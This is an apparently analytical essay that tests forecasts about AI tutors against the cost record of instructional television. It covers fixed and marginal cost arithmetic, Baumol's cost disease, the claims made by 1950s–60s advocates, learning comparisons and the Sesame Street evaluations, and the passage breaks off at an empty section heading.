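# Did television make education cheap? The record of mass teaching technologies as a test of forecasts about AI tutors

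## What does it mean to say that a technology will make education cheap?

Mass teaching technologies teach very large numbers of students at little extra cost per student. Instructional television, which delivers lessons for school or college courses, spread in the 1950s. Computer-assisted instruction (CAI) followed, using programs that set exercises and respond to students' answers. Massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join over the internet, usually free or for a small fee, drew enormous publicity in the 2010s. The newest are AI tutors, programs built on large language models that teach through conversation. Advocates of each technology have argued that it would make good teaching cheap, and some now expect AI to do the same for medical care.

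Nobody can yet check the AI forecasts against the school budgets of the 2030s. But older technologies have had years or decades to bring costs down, and their record is about the nearest thing to a test. Using that record requires knowing what "cheap" meant. UNESCO IIEP's *Cost factors in planning educational technology systems* (1977), a study from the UN agency's institute for educational planning, reviewed the hopes people had placed in instructional media: better quality, lower costs and wider access, particularly in rural areas. It added "or rather limit cost increase rates" in brackets after the hope for lower costs, which weakened it to a hope that costs would rise more slowly.

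The promise of cheap education combines four claims. The learning claim is that students learn as much as they would from ordinary teaching. The unit-cost claim is that an hour of teaching by the new method is cheap. The substitution claim is that the technology replaces staff time that a school would otherwise pay for. The spending claim is that total spending per student falls once all costs are counted.

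A technology can teach well at a low price per hour without reducing what education costs. A district can buy an excellent televised course for a few cents per pupil per hour and show it in classrooms where every teacher remains on full salary. The pupils learn, but the course adds to the existing teaching when it was supposed to replace some of it, so spending rises by the price of the course.

Unit cost is usually reported as cost per student-hour, the total yearly cost of a system divided by the hours of instruction its students receive. In *A Cost Analysis of Instructional Television in Hagerstown*, Klees and Wells (1976) calculated a unit cost of $0.44 per student-hour for a long-running project in Maryland, but that figure does not show how many teachers the district employed. A low unit cost is also of little value if the teaching is poor. In *The Costs and Costing of Distance/Open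 Education*, a guide for planners, Rumble distinguishes efficiency (cheap output) from effectiveness (output that meets the need) and warns that cutting costs for its own sake can damage effectiveness.

### How researchers measure learning

Schools that volunteer for a new technology tend to differ from schools that don't. They may have keener heads or richer parents, so their pupils might have done better anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which pupils, classes or schools get the technology. If the trial includes enough of them, the groups with and without the technology start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference in scores to the technology, within a margin of error.

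Education studies usually report differences in test scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On a test with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, an effect of 0.1 SD is ten points, which would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. An effect of 0.5 SD would lift the same student to about the 69th.

What the comparison group receives matters as much as the size of the effect. If one group gets ordinary lessons and the other gets ordinary lessons plus a program, the trial measures the program as a supplement. A good result is a reason to buy the program, but it is no evidence that pupils would learn as much with the program and fewer teachers, which a finance director hoping for savings would need to know.

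### The arithmetic of scale

The case for low unit cost rests on one equation:

average cost per student = F/N + V

F is the fixed cost, which doesn't depend on the number of students, N. It covers work such as writing the course, filming it and building the software. V is the marginal cost of each additional student. For example, a program might have a fixed cost of $1,000,000 and a marginal cost of $5.

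| Students (N) | Share of fixed cost (F/N) | Marginal cost (V) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | $5 | $105 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $5 | $6 |
| 10,000,000 | $0.10 | $5 | $5.10 |

The fall from $105 to $6 is an economy of scale, because the same outlay is spread over more users. The effect can be large in practice. Jamison and Klees, in *The Cost of instructional radio and television for developing countries*, concluded that television could cost from 1.5 to 15 US cents per student per hour, depending on the number of students. But the savings shrink as the audience grows. Going from one million students to ten million saves 90 cents per student, and the average cost can never fall below V. The wage of a human tutor who marks each student's essays is part of V, so a bigger audience doesn't lower that cost per student.

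Britain's Open University, which teaches at a distance, calculated the cheapest way to get an hour of video to the students on a course over four years. Rumble reports that posting each student a cassette to keep was cheapest for up to 526 students, and lending cassettes was cheapest for 527 to 935. Above that, broadcasting was cheapest, because the transmission fee of £737 an hour (in 1984 prices) stayed the same however many students watched. The cheapest method depended on the number of students because the cost of cassettes was nearly all marginal, while the cost of broadcasting was nearly all fixed.

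Rumble sets conditions for economies of scale that enthusiasts tend to overlook. The marginal cost has to be lower than in conventional teaching, and enough students have to enrol and not drop out. The number of courses must also stay under control, since each one adds a fixed cost and needs its own audience. Teaching this way is riskier than ordinary teaching because most of the money is spent before the first student enrols. Rumble cites a calculation that the ratio of fixed to variable course costs was 8 to 1 in conventional British universities and 2,000 to 1 at the Open University.

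### From a cheap program to a school's budget

If a school that spends $10,000 per pupil adds the $6 program and keeps all its staff, it will spend $10,006 per pupil. Making the program free would save only $6 of that. Actual spending is higher than in this example. American public schools spent $17,619 per pupil in fiscal 2024, up 6.6% from the previous year before adjusting for inflation, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Public School Spending Per Pupil Reaches Historic High in 2024* (2026).

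Suppose instead that the program lets the school raise its classes from 25 pupils to 30, and that a teacher costs $100,000 a year. The teacher's cost per pupil falls by about $667, from $4,000 to about $3,333. A school of 150 pupils would need five classes instead of six and pay one fewer salary. Including the cost of the program, spending per pupil is about $9,339. Nearly all of the saving comes from the larger classes, and it would be almost the same if the program cost $20. The school could also have moved to classes of 30 without the program, so the technology's contribution has to be keeping pupils from learning less in the larger classes.

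The $4,000 is plausible. The OECD's *Which factors influence teachers' salary cost?* gives an average of $3,993 in teachers' salaries per primary pupil across its mostly rich member countries in 2023. It attributes the figure to teachers' pay, pupils' hours of instruction, teachers' hours of teaching, and class size. A technology that changes none of these four doesn't change the salary bill. Larger classes would be the obvious way to lower it, but between 2015 and 2023 primary classes shrank in about two-thirds of countries, and the average class had 21 pupils. The OECD notes that some of this shrinkage may reflect falling numbers of children.

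Paid staff time includes work other than teaching. Helland and Tabarrok (2019) found in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* that instructional staff accounted for only about 53% of American school spending over the 65 years they examined, so nearly half went elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education* (2026) found that administrative automation was the most common subject in research on AI and costs at public universities, with seven studies, compared with five on digitalising teaching and its infrastructure.

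Real programs also have costs that a $6 licence fee leaves out. RAND's *The Cost of School-Based Educational Technology Programs* added up the costs of hardware, software, personnel, training, building work and materials at eight schools, and the lowest total was $142 per student per year. Schools designed around online teaching can look much cheaper. Education Next's *Understanding the Economics of Online Learning* discusses older estimates of about $10,000 per pupil for traditional American schools, $8,900 for those mixing online and classroom work and $6,400 for fully online ones. These are spending figures, so they give little indication of whether pupils learned as much.

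### Baumol's cost disease

The cost of ordinary teaching also rises while the technology improves. The usual explanation is the cost disease, which the economist William Baumol (1967) set out in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*. The standard illustration, which Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* credits to Baumol and William Bowen, is a string quartet. Helland and Tabarrok use Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which took four players 40 minutes in both 1826 and 2010, or about 2.66 hours of labour. Over that time the average production worker's hourly wage rose from $1.14 to $26.44 in real terms. At those wages, the labour in one performance cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, about 23 times as much.

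The mechanism needs only two sectors. Suppose a factory worker and a teacher both earn $20 an hour. In an hour the worker makes ten toasters, at a labour cost of $2 each, and the teacher gives one lesson, which costs $20. Over the next 35 years factory productivity grows by 2% a year and doubles. Wages double with it, to $40, and the school has to match them or lose its teachers to the factory. A toaster still costs $2 because the worker now makes twenty an hour, but a lesson costs $40 because the teacher still gives only one. In Baumol's algebra, a lesson costs (b/a)e^(rt) toasters after t years, where a is the number of lessons a teacher gives per hour, b is the number of toasters a factory worker initially makes per hour, and r is the growth rate of factory productivity. That number rises without limit.

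Nobody in this example becomes poorer, because an hour's wage still buys one lesson and now buys twice as many toasters. Helland and Tabarrok therefore dislike the word "disease", since the rising price of lessons is a by-product of progress elsewhere.

Teaching and medicine are the standard cases because, in Baumol's account, labour in such work is more or less what the customer is buying, while in other work it is merely a means to the product. Parents ask about class size and treat a smaller class as better, whereas nobody asks how many hours went into an air conditioner. Baumol already had closed-circuit television and teaching machines in mind when he called teaching "a clear-cut example". Medicine is similar, and Baumol (1995) attributed rising health costs to its "handicraft" technology. Both fields also depend on highly educated people, whose pay has risen faster than most. Helland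 and Tabarrok found the steepest price increases in American industries that combined slow productivity growth with many college graduates.

If the whole budget of the school with larger classes rises with wages at 2% a year, its spending will climb from $9,339 back to $10,000 in about three and a half years. Baumol called such one-off savings "merely palliatives" in the long run. That seems a little harsh, because the school would still be spending about 6.6% less than it otherwise would have. But the spending claim needs a baseline, because a technology may slow the growth of spending while the bill still rises every year. Anyone who had promised an actual fall would then be wrong.

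The cost disease is hard to dispute as arithmetic, but more contested as a history of American school costs. Slate Star Codex's broadly favourable *Book Review* of Helland and Tabarrok objects that teachers' salaries were only about 6% higher than in 1970, while spending per pupil had more than doubled. Part of the explanation is that schools chose to hire more adults per pupil, which is different from labour becoming more expensive. Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* accepts the mechanism but blames government spending for amplifying it. Productivity statistics won't settle the matter, and staffing and spending are safer measures. Measured productivity in education and health fell substantially in Britain and Finland between 1995 and 2020, but *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement* (2025) argues that the standard figures can mislead badly, partly because they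 value output by what it cost to produce. By that method, a school that taught just as well with fewer staff could appear to be producing less.

The cost disease also does not prove that teaching can never become cheap, because it holds only as long as a lesson needs the same amount of human time. Baumol acknowledged that the mass media had created "close substitutes for live performance", with spectacular gains in productivity, and he left room for a "complete revolution in our approach to teaching". Helland and Tabarrok are less convinced by recordings, noting that people pay about $100 for a concert when the same piece costs $10 or nothing as a file, but they suggest online teaching as a possible remedy. With AI, the cost disease can also apply within a single job. Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, an essay for a venture capital firm, expects the parts that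 still require a person to become very expensive as the rest gets cheap.

### The price of schooling and the price of learning

In one sense the forecasters have already been right, because learning something has become cheaper even as schooling has become more expensive. Helland and Tabarrok's inflation-adjusted price index, set at 100 in 1950, had reached 534 for schools and 586 for higher education by 2016. Yglesias (2022) illustrates the fall in the price of learning in *Why hasn't technology disrupted higher education already?* Free videos taught a self-described unhandy person enough to get a broken dishwasher running again, though imperfectly, and it died for good about a year and a half later. Books had a similar effect long before. Medieval lecturers read aloud because manuscripts were too expensive for students to own, and printing removed that reason.

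Schools and universities sell more than information. They certify what students know, and they employ people who notice whether students have done the work. Yglesias compares this to paying a personal trainer, because instructions for lifting weights are free everywhere, but a person who dislikes exercise lifts more with a trainer present. Free material is most useful to people who would have studied anyway. Stanford and the University of Texas both date from the late nineteenth century, when people could already study from books at home and sit an examination set by someone else.

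## What did the advocates of television promise?

The hope that a machine could bring the best teaching to everyone is older than television. In 1913 Thomas Edison predicted that books would soon be obsolete in schools and that motion pictures would completely change the school system within ten years. Edison sold films, and his forecast was about textbooks, which are a small part of school costs. Benjamin Darrow, who founded the Ohio School of the Air in 1929 to broadcast lessons by radio, came closer to the argument later made for television when he wrote in 1932 that radio would make the finest teachers available everywhere. But he called the book *Radio: The Assistant Teacher*, which implies that radio would help teachers rather than replace them. Bertrand Russell had already satirised the idea in 1931 by imagining one teacher addressing a whole country.

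These forecasts were about better teaching, or more of it. The number of teachers became central to the forecasts in the 1950s, when American schools could not find enough teachers.

### The shortage argument

Baby-boom children were reaching school faster than colleges could train teachers. In 1954 the National Education Association, the largest teachers' organisation, estimated that elementary schools needed 85,000 new teachers and would probably get 45,000 from that summer's graduates, according to Time's *Report Card*. At the start of a later school year, Time put the total teacher shortage at 195,000 and calculated that filling the need would in theory take nearly half of the next decade's college graduates. The magazine expected more than 750 schools to have classroom television soon, and all the others eventually.

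Harvey White, a physicist at Berkeley, argued in *Physics Course on TV* (1957) that if schools paid teachers more, industry and government would raise their own salaries to keep the people they wanted. His argument was close to the cost disease that Baumol described in a paper ten years later. White concluded that schools and colleges would have to raise the number of students per teacher, "whether we like it or not", and find a way to do it while keeping standards up. He thought television and film were one of the most promising ways.

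That is an unusually frank substitution claim, but it doesn't imply that anyone's budget will fall. Suppose a school has ten teaching posts and can fill only eight. If television lets eight teachers do the work of ten, the school has solved its problem, but it still pays eight salaries, as it did before. Television saves money only in comparison with a full staff, which the school could not have hired. Advocates could therefore promise to relieve the shortage without promising to lower spending, and many did.

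The argument also depended on the teacher shortage lasting. In *Automation and Technology in Education* (1966), a report on television and its successors, the Joint Economic Committee of Congress remarked that a growing supply of teachers would weaken the argument. A district with plenty of applicants would want television only if it taught better than teachers or cost less.

### What the Ford Foundation paid for

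The Ford Foundation was the largest backer of educational television. In 1951 it set up the Fund for the Advancement of Education to finance experiments in schools and colleges. By November 1957 Ford money accounted for $27.4 million of the roughly $60 million invested in noncommercial educational television, according to *ETV* (1957), a survey by the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting. The country had 28 noncommercial educational stations, which together broadcast about 800 hours a week of lessons and other programmes.

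In the same year the Fund published *Schools for Tomorrow* by Alexander Stoddard. The NAEB Newsletter's *Teaching by TV* (1957), which went to educational broadcasters, recommended the book for its discussion of the teacher shortage and of television as "an integral part of instruction at all levels". This was more ambitious than showing pupils an occasional programme, because a televised course with a regular place in the timetable could, at least in principle, release a teacher for other work.

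The Foundation and the Fund explained their reasoning in a joint report. Senator Warren Magnuson read a passage from it at hearings published as the U.S. Senate's *Educational Television* (1961), identifying it only as a report from the two bodies, which is the subtitle of their *Teaching by Television* (1959; second edition 1961). They wrote that enrolments were rising and able teachers were scarce, so educators were looking for "new ways of multiplying the effectiveness of the good teachers", and that television was one of the most promising. The passage leaves unclear whether an ordinary teacher would remain in every room where the good one appeared on screen.

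White's course gives a better idea of what the Fund had in mind. It grew out of a lunch in December 1955 between Alvin Eurich of the Fund, two school superintendents and the manager of Pittsburgh's educational station. In the 1956–57 school year White taught 162 half-hour physics lessons on air, with a crew of twelve. In 57 of them pupils took part in a laboratory experiment by copying down readings from close-ups of a stopwatch or a metre stick. Twelve high schools had signed up when the year opened, and by spring the same crew was serving 44. A film company recorded every lesson in colour for use elsewhere. The films were expensive, and White suggested that as many as twenty schools could share a set.

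Pupils cannot question a film, so White proposed a discussion period each day after the lesson. If a school had no physics teacher, any well-trained teacher could lead the discussion, because pupils could generally answer about 80% of one another's questions and find most of the other answers in the textbook. The school could then use a teacher who was easier to find, but it would still have to pay an adult to sit with each class, and pay for the films as well.

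William Benton, a former senator, owned Encyclopaedia Britannica, the parent of the company that filmed White. In *Oral essays on education*, a recorded discussion, he admired a more drastic use of television, a class of 300 children in Miami. Their teachers were among the best of the regular local staff and could spend all day preparing 30 or 60 minutes of teaching. In rooms of 30, the children would have needed ten teachers, so even with three adults in the hall, seven would be free for that period. Benton congratulated the Ford Foundation and presented the method as a way to relieve the shortage, but didn't suggest that Miami should employ fewer people.

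### The promise of reach

In October 1958 White began teaching a much larger class on NBC's *Continental Classroom*, a series of college courses shown early on weekday mornings until 1963. His physics course was the first, and it was intended largely for high-school science teachers who needed to update their knowledge. Well over a hundred stations carried it and hundreds of colleges offered credit, although viewers far outnumbered enrolled students. The promise of the series was to reach people whom college lectures could not. The teachers who watched kept their usual jobs and salaries, and no school's staffing depended on the broadcasts.

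Politicians mostly talked about television in this way too. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy wrote to the country's educational broadcasters that television could "teach more things to more people in less time than anything yet devised". In the letter, reprinted in the U.S. Senate hearings, Kennedy complained of appalling shortages of money, teachers and classrooms, yet he called television a valuable "supplement" to formal education. In his *Address to Champaign Community Schools General Staff Meeting*, Sargent Shriver, who became the first head of the Peace Corps, said he wanted film and television to carry "rare and unusual teachers" to far more students. He also proposed higher salaries, more recruitment and better training, all of which cost money.

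The case for extending teaching by television was strongest where schools offered so little that a televised course could be an improvement without matching a good teacher in the room. Erling Jorgensen, who directed Montana's educational television project, told the senators that 700 of the state's schools had one room and one teacher. In one small high school, the only science course was a semester of chemistry every other year, taught by someone who had prepared for it with a year of biology. Some supporters also hoped to get round racial segregation. In 1963 Jack Gould, a critic at the New York Times, looked forward to remote Black rural schools sharing the teaching resources of a state capital.

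### Promises about money

The bill before the senators in 1961 offered each state up to $1 million for transmitting equipment, but the states would have to provide the land and buildings and pay the running costs. The witnesses who supported the bill were generally careful not to promise savings.

William Harley, president of the National Association of Educational Broadcasters, forecast a shortage of about 250,000 trained teachers by 1963. In a statement, the association said television would help by raising "the productivity of good teachers" and allowing changes in teachers' workloads. It denied promoting television as a replacement for teachers or buildings, and added, "We need better education—not cheaper education." But it also praised television's "economy" in comparison with outdated approaches, so it seems to have wanted credit for efficiency without alarming teachers.

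John Schwarzwalder, who managed a station in St. Paul, Minnesota, reported an actual price of slightly less than a cent per child per lesson. His station was teaching Spanish to 30,000 fourth-graders in 1,000 classrooms, so each lesson cost under $300 for the whole audience. A year earlier, only 59 pupils in those classrooms had been learning any foreign language. Schwarzwalder had heard that the United States did not have a thousand Spanish teachers qualified for elementary schools. Without television, the pupils would have had no Spanish lessons. The schools had not been paying a thousand Spanish teachers and were unlikely to, so the broadcasts were a small new expense rather than a saving on wages.

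James Aubrey, president of the CBS television network, expected television to "effect some economies in the cost of education", though he gave no figure and insisted that it would never replace classroom teaching. Jorgensen, who had visited about 30 cities that used television in schools and colleges, had heard of large savings in capital expenditure in some places and of better teaching "at less than conventional costs" in others. Montana's legislators were under pressure to hold spending at its current level while enrolments grew. The state had about 147,500 pupils and expected at least 20,000 more by 1966, so a flat budget would have meant roughly 12% less for each pupil. Jorgensen thought that television could be an effective way to solve such problems, though "not the only solution nor the total solution". This comes close to the claim that television would reduce spending, but it is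 weaker because spending could still grow, only more slowly than the number of pupils.

Tucker recalled a bolder promise in *Technology in the Classroom* (2015). In 1965, when Tucker was working on a project to bring television and other new media into schools, people said that television could bring the world's best teachers to every American student "at very little cost". This claim was only about unit cost. Tucker was remembering unnamed advocates after fifty years, so the account is better evidence of the mood than of any one person's promise.

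| Who | What they promised | Claims involved |
|---|---|---|
| White, 1957 | More students per teacher, with standards kept up | Learning, substitution |
| Ford Foundation and the Fund, 1959–61 | Good teachers reach more students | Learning; substitution left open |
| Benton, undated | Very large classes relieve the shortage | Learning, substitution |
| Kennedy, 1960 | More teaching for more people, as a supplement | Learning |
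| Harley's association, 1961 | Better education and more productive teachers | Learning, with a hint of unit cost |
| Schwarzwalder, 1961 | Spanish for under a cent per child per lesson | Learning, unit cost |
| Aubrey, 1961 | "Some economies", without replacing classrooms | Spending, with no amount |
| Jorgensen, 1961 | Better teaching, and help for a strained budget | Learning, unit cost, spending in a weak form |

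Nobody in the table said how much school spending would fall. If American schools spent more per pupil after buying television sets, that would be strong evidence against the people Tucker remembered only if they meant the whole budget. It would be very weak evidence against Kennedy. White's statement is easier to test. The view that schools had no choice but to put more students in front of each teacher was a forecast about staffing, which schools record.

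### The doubts at the time

Some commercial broadcasters thought educational television was a waste of the airwaves. The federal government had reserved about 250 channels for education in 1952, and Broadcasting Telecasting reported that educators were using barely a tenth of them five years later. Supporters answered that the number of stations had tripled in two years. By the 1961 hearings, about 54 of 268 reserved channels were in use, which was the reason for the bill. A station was a large fixed cost, which Aubrey's engineers put at $400,000 to $500,000, and a community had to pay it before seeing any lessons.

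Teachers worried that television would take their jobs or diminish them. The NAEB Newsletter's *Classroom TV No Threat to Teachers* (1957) reported fears that they would become "baby sitters" and "monitors". Jean Moser taught history in Hagerstown, Maryland, where the county had begun sending lessons to its schools by cable. After nearly a year of sharing classes with teachers on the screen, she called these fears unfounded. At the Senate hearing Gale McGee, a Wyoming senator, hoped that an educational network would not come "in lieu of professors", and Magnuson joked about adding a labour clause to protect them. Magnuson also suggested to a witness that opponents needed convincing that television merely supplemented ordinary teaching. This was a sensible way to win teachers over, but any large saving would depend on television replacing ordinary teaching.

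School staff reported more practical problems with televised lessons. Gork (1961) found in *A Comparative Study of Selected Elementary School Teachers' and Administrators' Attitudes* that the two greatest were the additional time and effort required of the classroom teacher and the inflexibility of following a course that someone elsewhere had chosen. The extra work made television an unpromising way to economise on teachers. Jorgensen, though enthusiastic about television, also warned that it could multiply mediocre teaching as easily as excellent teaching.

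A school superintendent named Michael said most plainly that television was not expected to save money, in the keynote address at a conference on closed-circuit television that the Educational Screen & Audio-Visual Guide reported in August 1960. Michael expected the system to bring "better quality education" and to redeploy teachers without replacing them. Michael thought students would eventually spend 40% of their time in large groups, 20% in groups of 10 to 15, and 40% in individual training. If one adult can supervise 200 students in front of a screen, or 30 working on their own, this timetable needs one adult for every 28 to 35 students. That is about what a school with ordinary classes of 30 already needs, because the small groups take up most of the teachers that the large groups free.

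## Did pupils learn as much from television as from a teacher in the room?

Using television so that one adult can supervise 200 students is a poor bargain if the students learn less. Researchers ran hundreds of comparisons in the 1950s and 1960s, usually by teaching a course to one group by television and to another face to face, then giving both groups the same exam. Wilbur Schramm, who studied communication at Stanford, concluded in *What we know about Learning from Instructional Television* (1962) that the average student would probably learn about as much either way.

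Five years later, Schramm and Godwin Chu gathered 421 such comparisons from 207 studies in *Learning from Television*. In 308 of them there was no statistically significant difference, so chance could plausibly account for any gap in scores. Television did better in 63 and ordinary teaching in 50. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media*, a survey by Jamison, Suppes and Wells (1973), repeats these counts.

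Television did best with younger children. In elementary schools, ten comparisons favored television and four favored ordinary teaching. Colleges accounted for 28 of the 50 comparisons that favored ordinary teaching. The subject taught mattered less. Television did at least as well as ordinary teaching in 86% of the comparisons in science, 89% in mathematics and 96% in the humanities, although these figures count every statistically insignificant result as a success for television.

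Many of the studies were poor. In 1963 Stickell examined 250 comparisons and found only ten with fully adequate controls and statistics. None of the ten showed a significant difference. Another 23 partly met the standard, and three of those showed a significant difference, each time in favour of television.

Dubin and Hedley (1969) looked only at colleges, where 102 comparisons favoured television and 89 favoured ordinary teaching. When they also took account of the size of the differences, ordinary teaching came out slightly but significantly ahead. That lead fell almost to zero without the 26 comparisons involving two-way television, which let students put questions to the lecturer during a live broadcast. This is odd, because the obvious complaint about televised lectures was that students couldn't ask questions.

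### What "no significant difference" means

A small study can easily miss a real difference. If a researcher compares two classes of 30 pupils, their average scores must differ by about half an SD to count as significant at the usual 5% level. If television lowered scores by 0.3 SD, enough to move a median pupil down to the 38th percentile, a study of this size would detect the loss only about one time in five. Detecting a loss of 0.1 SD reliably would take about 1,600 pupils in each group.

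Several hundred small studies together are more informative. If television had lowered scores by 0.3 SD everywhere, and every study had been this small, nearly 90 of the 421 comparisons would have significantly favoured ordinary teaching and almost none would have favoured television. In fact, 63 favoured television and 50 favoured ordinary teaching, so a large average loss is unlikely. Some televised courses were probably better than the live version, though, and others worse. Chance alone would produce about 21 significant results in 421 comparisons, and Chu and Schramm found 113, although weak controls may explain some of the excess.

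To isolate the effect of the medium, researchers in the stricter experiments kept the lecturer, content and style of presentation as similar as they could, so they often compared a lecture with the same lecture on a screen. Jamison and colleagues thought such designs were almost certain to find no difference. They expected larger differences from programmes that used television's own strengths, but acknowledged that no experiment had confirmed this.

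Equal results also don't show that television can replace a teacher if one stayed in the classroom, as in Hagerstown. Jamison and colleagues reported the same weakness in radio research, because the broadcasts often carried little of the instruction or the classroom teacher took part. Short trials could also make television look more effective than it was. Chu and Schramm found signs that students who had just begun using television were responding to the novelty and attention of an experiment, which is known as a Hawthorne effect.

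Experiments that changed the staffing are more useful for testing the substitution claim. In the early 1960s Popham replaced the live lectures in a graduate course with tape recordings, followed by a discussion. Popham led the discussion in the first experiment, and a relatively untrained student led it in the second. Popham found no significant difference from conventional teaching in either experiment. The second result supports White's idea that someone other than a subject specialist could lead the discussion after a recorded lesson, but graduate students need much less supervision than the high-school pupils White had in mind.

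### Clark, Kozma and the delivery truck

Richard Clark, an educational psychologist, thought researchers should stop making these comparisons. In *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* (1983), Clark called media "mere vehicles that deliver instruction but do not influence student achievement", just as the truck that delivers groceries doesn't change anyone's nutrition. On this view, students learn from the method, such as a clear explanation or practice with feedback, and any medium that can carry the method will do. When a new medium seemed to teach better, Clark suspected that its lessons had used a better method or benefited from novelty. Clark noted that the advantage largely disappeared in studies where the same teacher had prepared both versions.

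Clark did accept that media could affect how quickly students learned and how much the teaching cost. If so, when test scores are equal, a school can save money by choosing the cheapest medium that can deliver a good teaching method.

Robert Kozma replied in *Learning with Media* (1991) and *Will Media Influence Learning?* (1994) that medium and method are harder to separate, because a medium makes some methods practical and others not. One of Kozma's examples was a videodisc series of adventure stories that posed mathematical problems. Children searched back through the film for the numbers they needed. A teacher could tell the same story aloud, but the class could not search it. Kozma thought that if researchers had found little effect of media on learning, it might be because designers had not yet used media well.

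Jamison and colleagues describe an experiment at Iowa State University in which 290 students in an introductory psychology course chose to learn from audio tapes and 408 chose live lectures by the person who had recorded them. Overall the two groups did about equally well. But among students who had ranked lowest in their high-school classes, those with tapes did better, possibly because they could replay what they had missed. Only five tape students dropped out, compared with 58 from the lectures. Because the students chose their own groups, the tapes may not fully explain these differences. Clark could say that repetition was what helped, and that a lecturer could repeat things too. Kozma could answer that the tape let each student repeat things separately. I see no reason to choose between them on the question of cost, because students can replay a tape almost for free, whereas a lecturer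 has to be paid to repeat the material.

### What the tests left out

Clark and Kozma were arguing about learning, which researchers mostly measured with tests. Carnoy and Levin, two Stanford economists, had already objected in *Evaluation of Educational Media* (1975) that this focus was too narrow, because schools also socialise children, bring them into contact with teachers and other students, and award qualifications that employers recognise. They cited research suggesting that these other effects mattered more for later earnings than test scores did.

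They also complained that evaluators usually tested only what the technology was meant to teach. A classroom teacher has wider aims, so a televised mathematics course might match the teacher on a mathematics test while doing less for pupils in other ways. Their examples included Telesecundaria, Mexico's televised secondary schools, whose pupils scored similarly on tests to pupils in ordinary schools but were less likely to want a university education. But the Telesecundaria pupils were rural and the others urban, so their surroundings might explain the difference in ambition.

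Carnoy and Levin suspected that evaluators who worked closely with a project gave it the benefit of the doubt on both costs and learning. They acknowledged that they were sceptics and that sceptics also have biases, and they did not claim that a more balanced evaluation would reach a different conclusion. Their objection therefore does not refute the test results, but it limits the claim about learning to the skills tested.

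Examinations also don't measure whether people liked being taught by television. Chu and Schramm found that pupils and teachers liked it more in elementary schools than in high schools and colleges, and that administrators liked it more than teachers did. Liking it did not always go with learning from it. In a 1956 experiment, 312 chemistry students spent five weeks in a large lecture hall and five weeks in a small television classroom. Given the choice afterwards, about a third continued with television, and many had no strong preference.

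College students generally preferred a small discussion class to television, and television to a large lecture. They therefore welcomed television most as an alternative to large lectures, which were already fairly cheap because one salary was spread over hundreds of students. Professors were also broadly favourable to television, according to Dubin and Hedley, but a substantial majority would rather have sent their own children to a university that did not use it for large introductory classes.

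### Sesame Street

*Sesame Street*, which began in November 1969, taught letters, numbers and other basic skills to preschool children through puppets, songs and short films rather than filmed lectures. Its makers particularly wanted to reach poor families. Only 9% of American three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds attended preschool in 1970, so for most viewers the alternative to the show was ordinary life at home. It is easier for television to improve on no teaching than to match a classroom teacher. Chu and Schramm had found nine studies that compared televised teaching with no teaching, and the pupils taught by television did better in all nine.

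The Children's Television Workshop, which produced Sesame Street, hired the Educational Testing Service (ETS) to measure what children learned from it. For *The First Year of Sesame Street*, Ball and Bogatz (1970) tested 943 children before and after the first season. ETS had encouraged a randomly chosen group to watch and planned to compare them with the rest, but so many of the rest also watched that the experiment failed. ETS could then only compare frequent and infrequent viewers. Time reported that among disadvantaged children, those who watched infrequently gained 9% and those who watched more than five times a week gained 24%. Parents who made sure their children watched every day may also have taught them more at home, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the programme contributed.

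The second-year evaluation used a better design. In Winston-Salem and Los Angeles, where many poor families could not receive the show, ETS gave a random selection of them cable television or a converter for their sets. On a standard vocabulary test, the scores of children in the chosen families rose by 1.7 points and those of the other children fell by 3.7. In *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, Kearney and Levine (2016) calculate this difference of 5.4 points as 0.36 standard deviations, which would lift a median child to about the 64th percentile. They equate it to roughly an extra year of learning.

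But ETS had also encouraged the chosen families to watch. *Sesame Street Revisited* (1975), by Cook, Appleton and colleagues, reanalysed the data to separate the effect of the show from that of the encouragement. According to Buckingham's history of the dispute, *Measuring and debating effectiveness*, they found that without encouragement, children gained only in recognising letters and numbers and understanding simple relations, and even these gains were very small or statistically insignificant. Cook and colleagues also argued that the show was probably widening the gap between rich and poor children, because better-off children seemed to watch more. Ball and Bogatz replied that closing the gap had never been a goal. Buckingham finds this implausible because the Workshop had often said that it was.

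Kearney and Levine found a way to study children whom nobody had encouraged. Only about two-thirds of Americans lived where they could receive the show. Many stations carried it on ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels, whose signals were weaker over distance and which nearly half of households with a television could not pick up at all. Regulators had assigned the channels years earlier, so reception had little to do with how much parents cared about education. Kearney and Levine used the 1980 census to see whether children were in the right school grade for their age, and compared counties with good and bad reception:

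effect = (younger − older, good reception) − (younger − older, bad reception)

"Younger" is the share of children in the right grade among those who were below school age when the show began, and "older" is the same share among those who had already started school. Subtracting the older children's results removes lasting differences between counties. A rise of 30 percentage points in the share of households able to receive the show, about the gap between good and bad reception, increased the share of children in the right grade by 3.2 percentage points. About 20% of children were behind, so this means roughly 16% fewer fell behind. The effect was larger for boys and in poorer counties.

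The method has weaknesses because Kearney and Levine knew who could receive the show but not who watched it, and they had to assume that children still lived near where they had grown up. Exposure to the show had no detectable effect on how far people went in school, and no clear effect on test scores by the end of high school. Estimated wages in adulthood were about 0.9% higher, but the published version, *Early Childhood Education by Television*, describes the long-term estimates as "generally imprecise".

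*Sesame Street* cost about $5 per child per year in 2016 prices, so even a modest benefit was a bargain. According to a history that Kearney and Levine quote, officials in the Nixon administration asked why the government should spend over a thousand dollars per child on Head Start, its preschool programme for poor families, when *Sesame Street* could reach the same children for 65 cents. Edward Zigler, who oversaw Head Start, asked how long a poor child would have to watch *Sesame Street* to get a tooth filled. Head Start also provided medical and dental care and worked with families, so the officials were counting its full cost but only part of what it did. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney was encouraged by how much three-year-olds could learn from a well-designed programme, but thought it would be a mistake to replace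 preschool with television.

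## Did television lower the cost of schooling?

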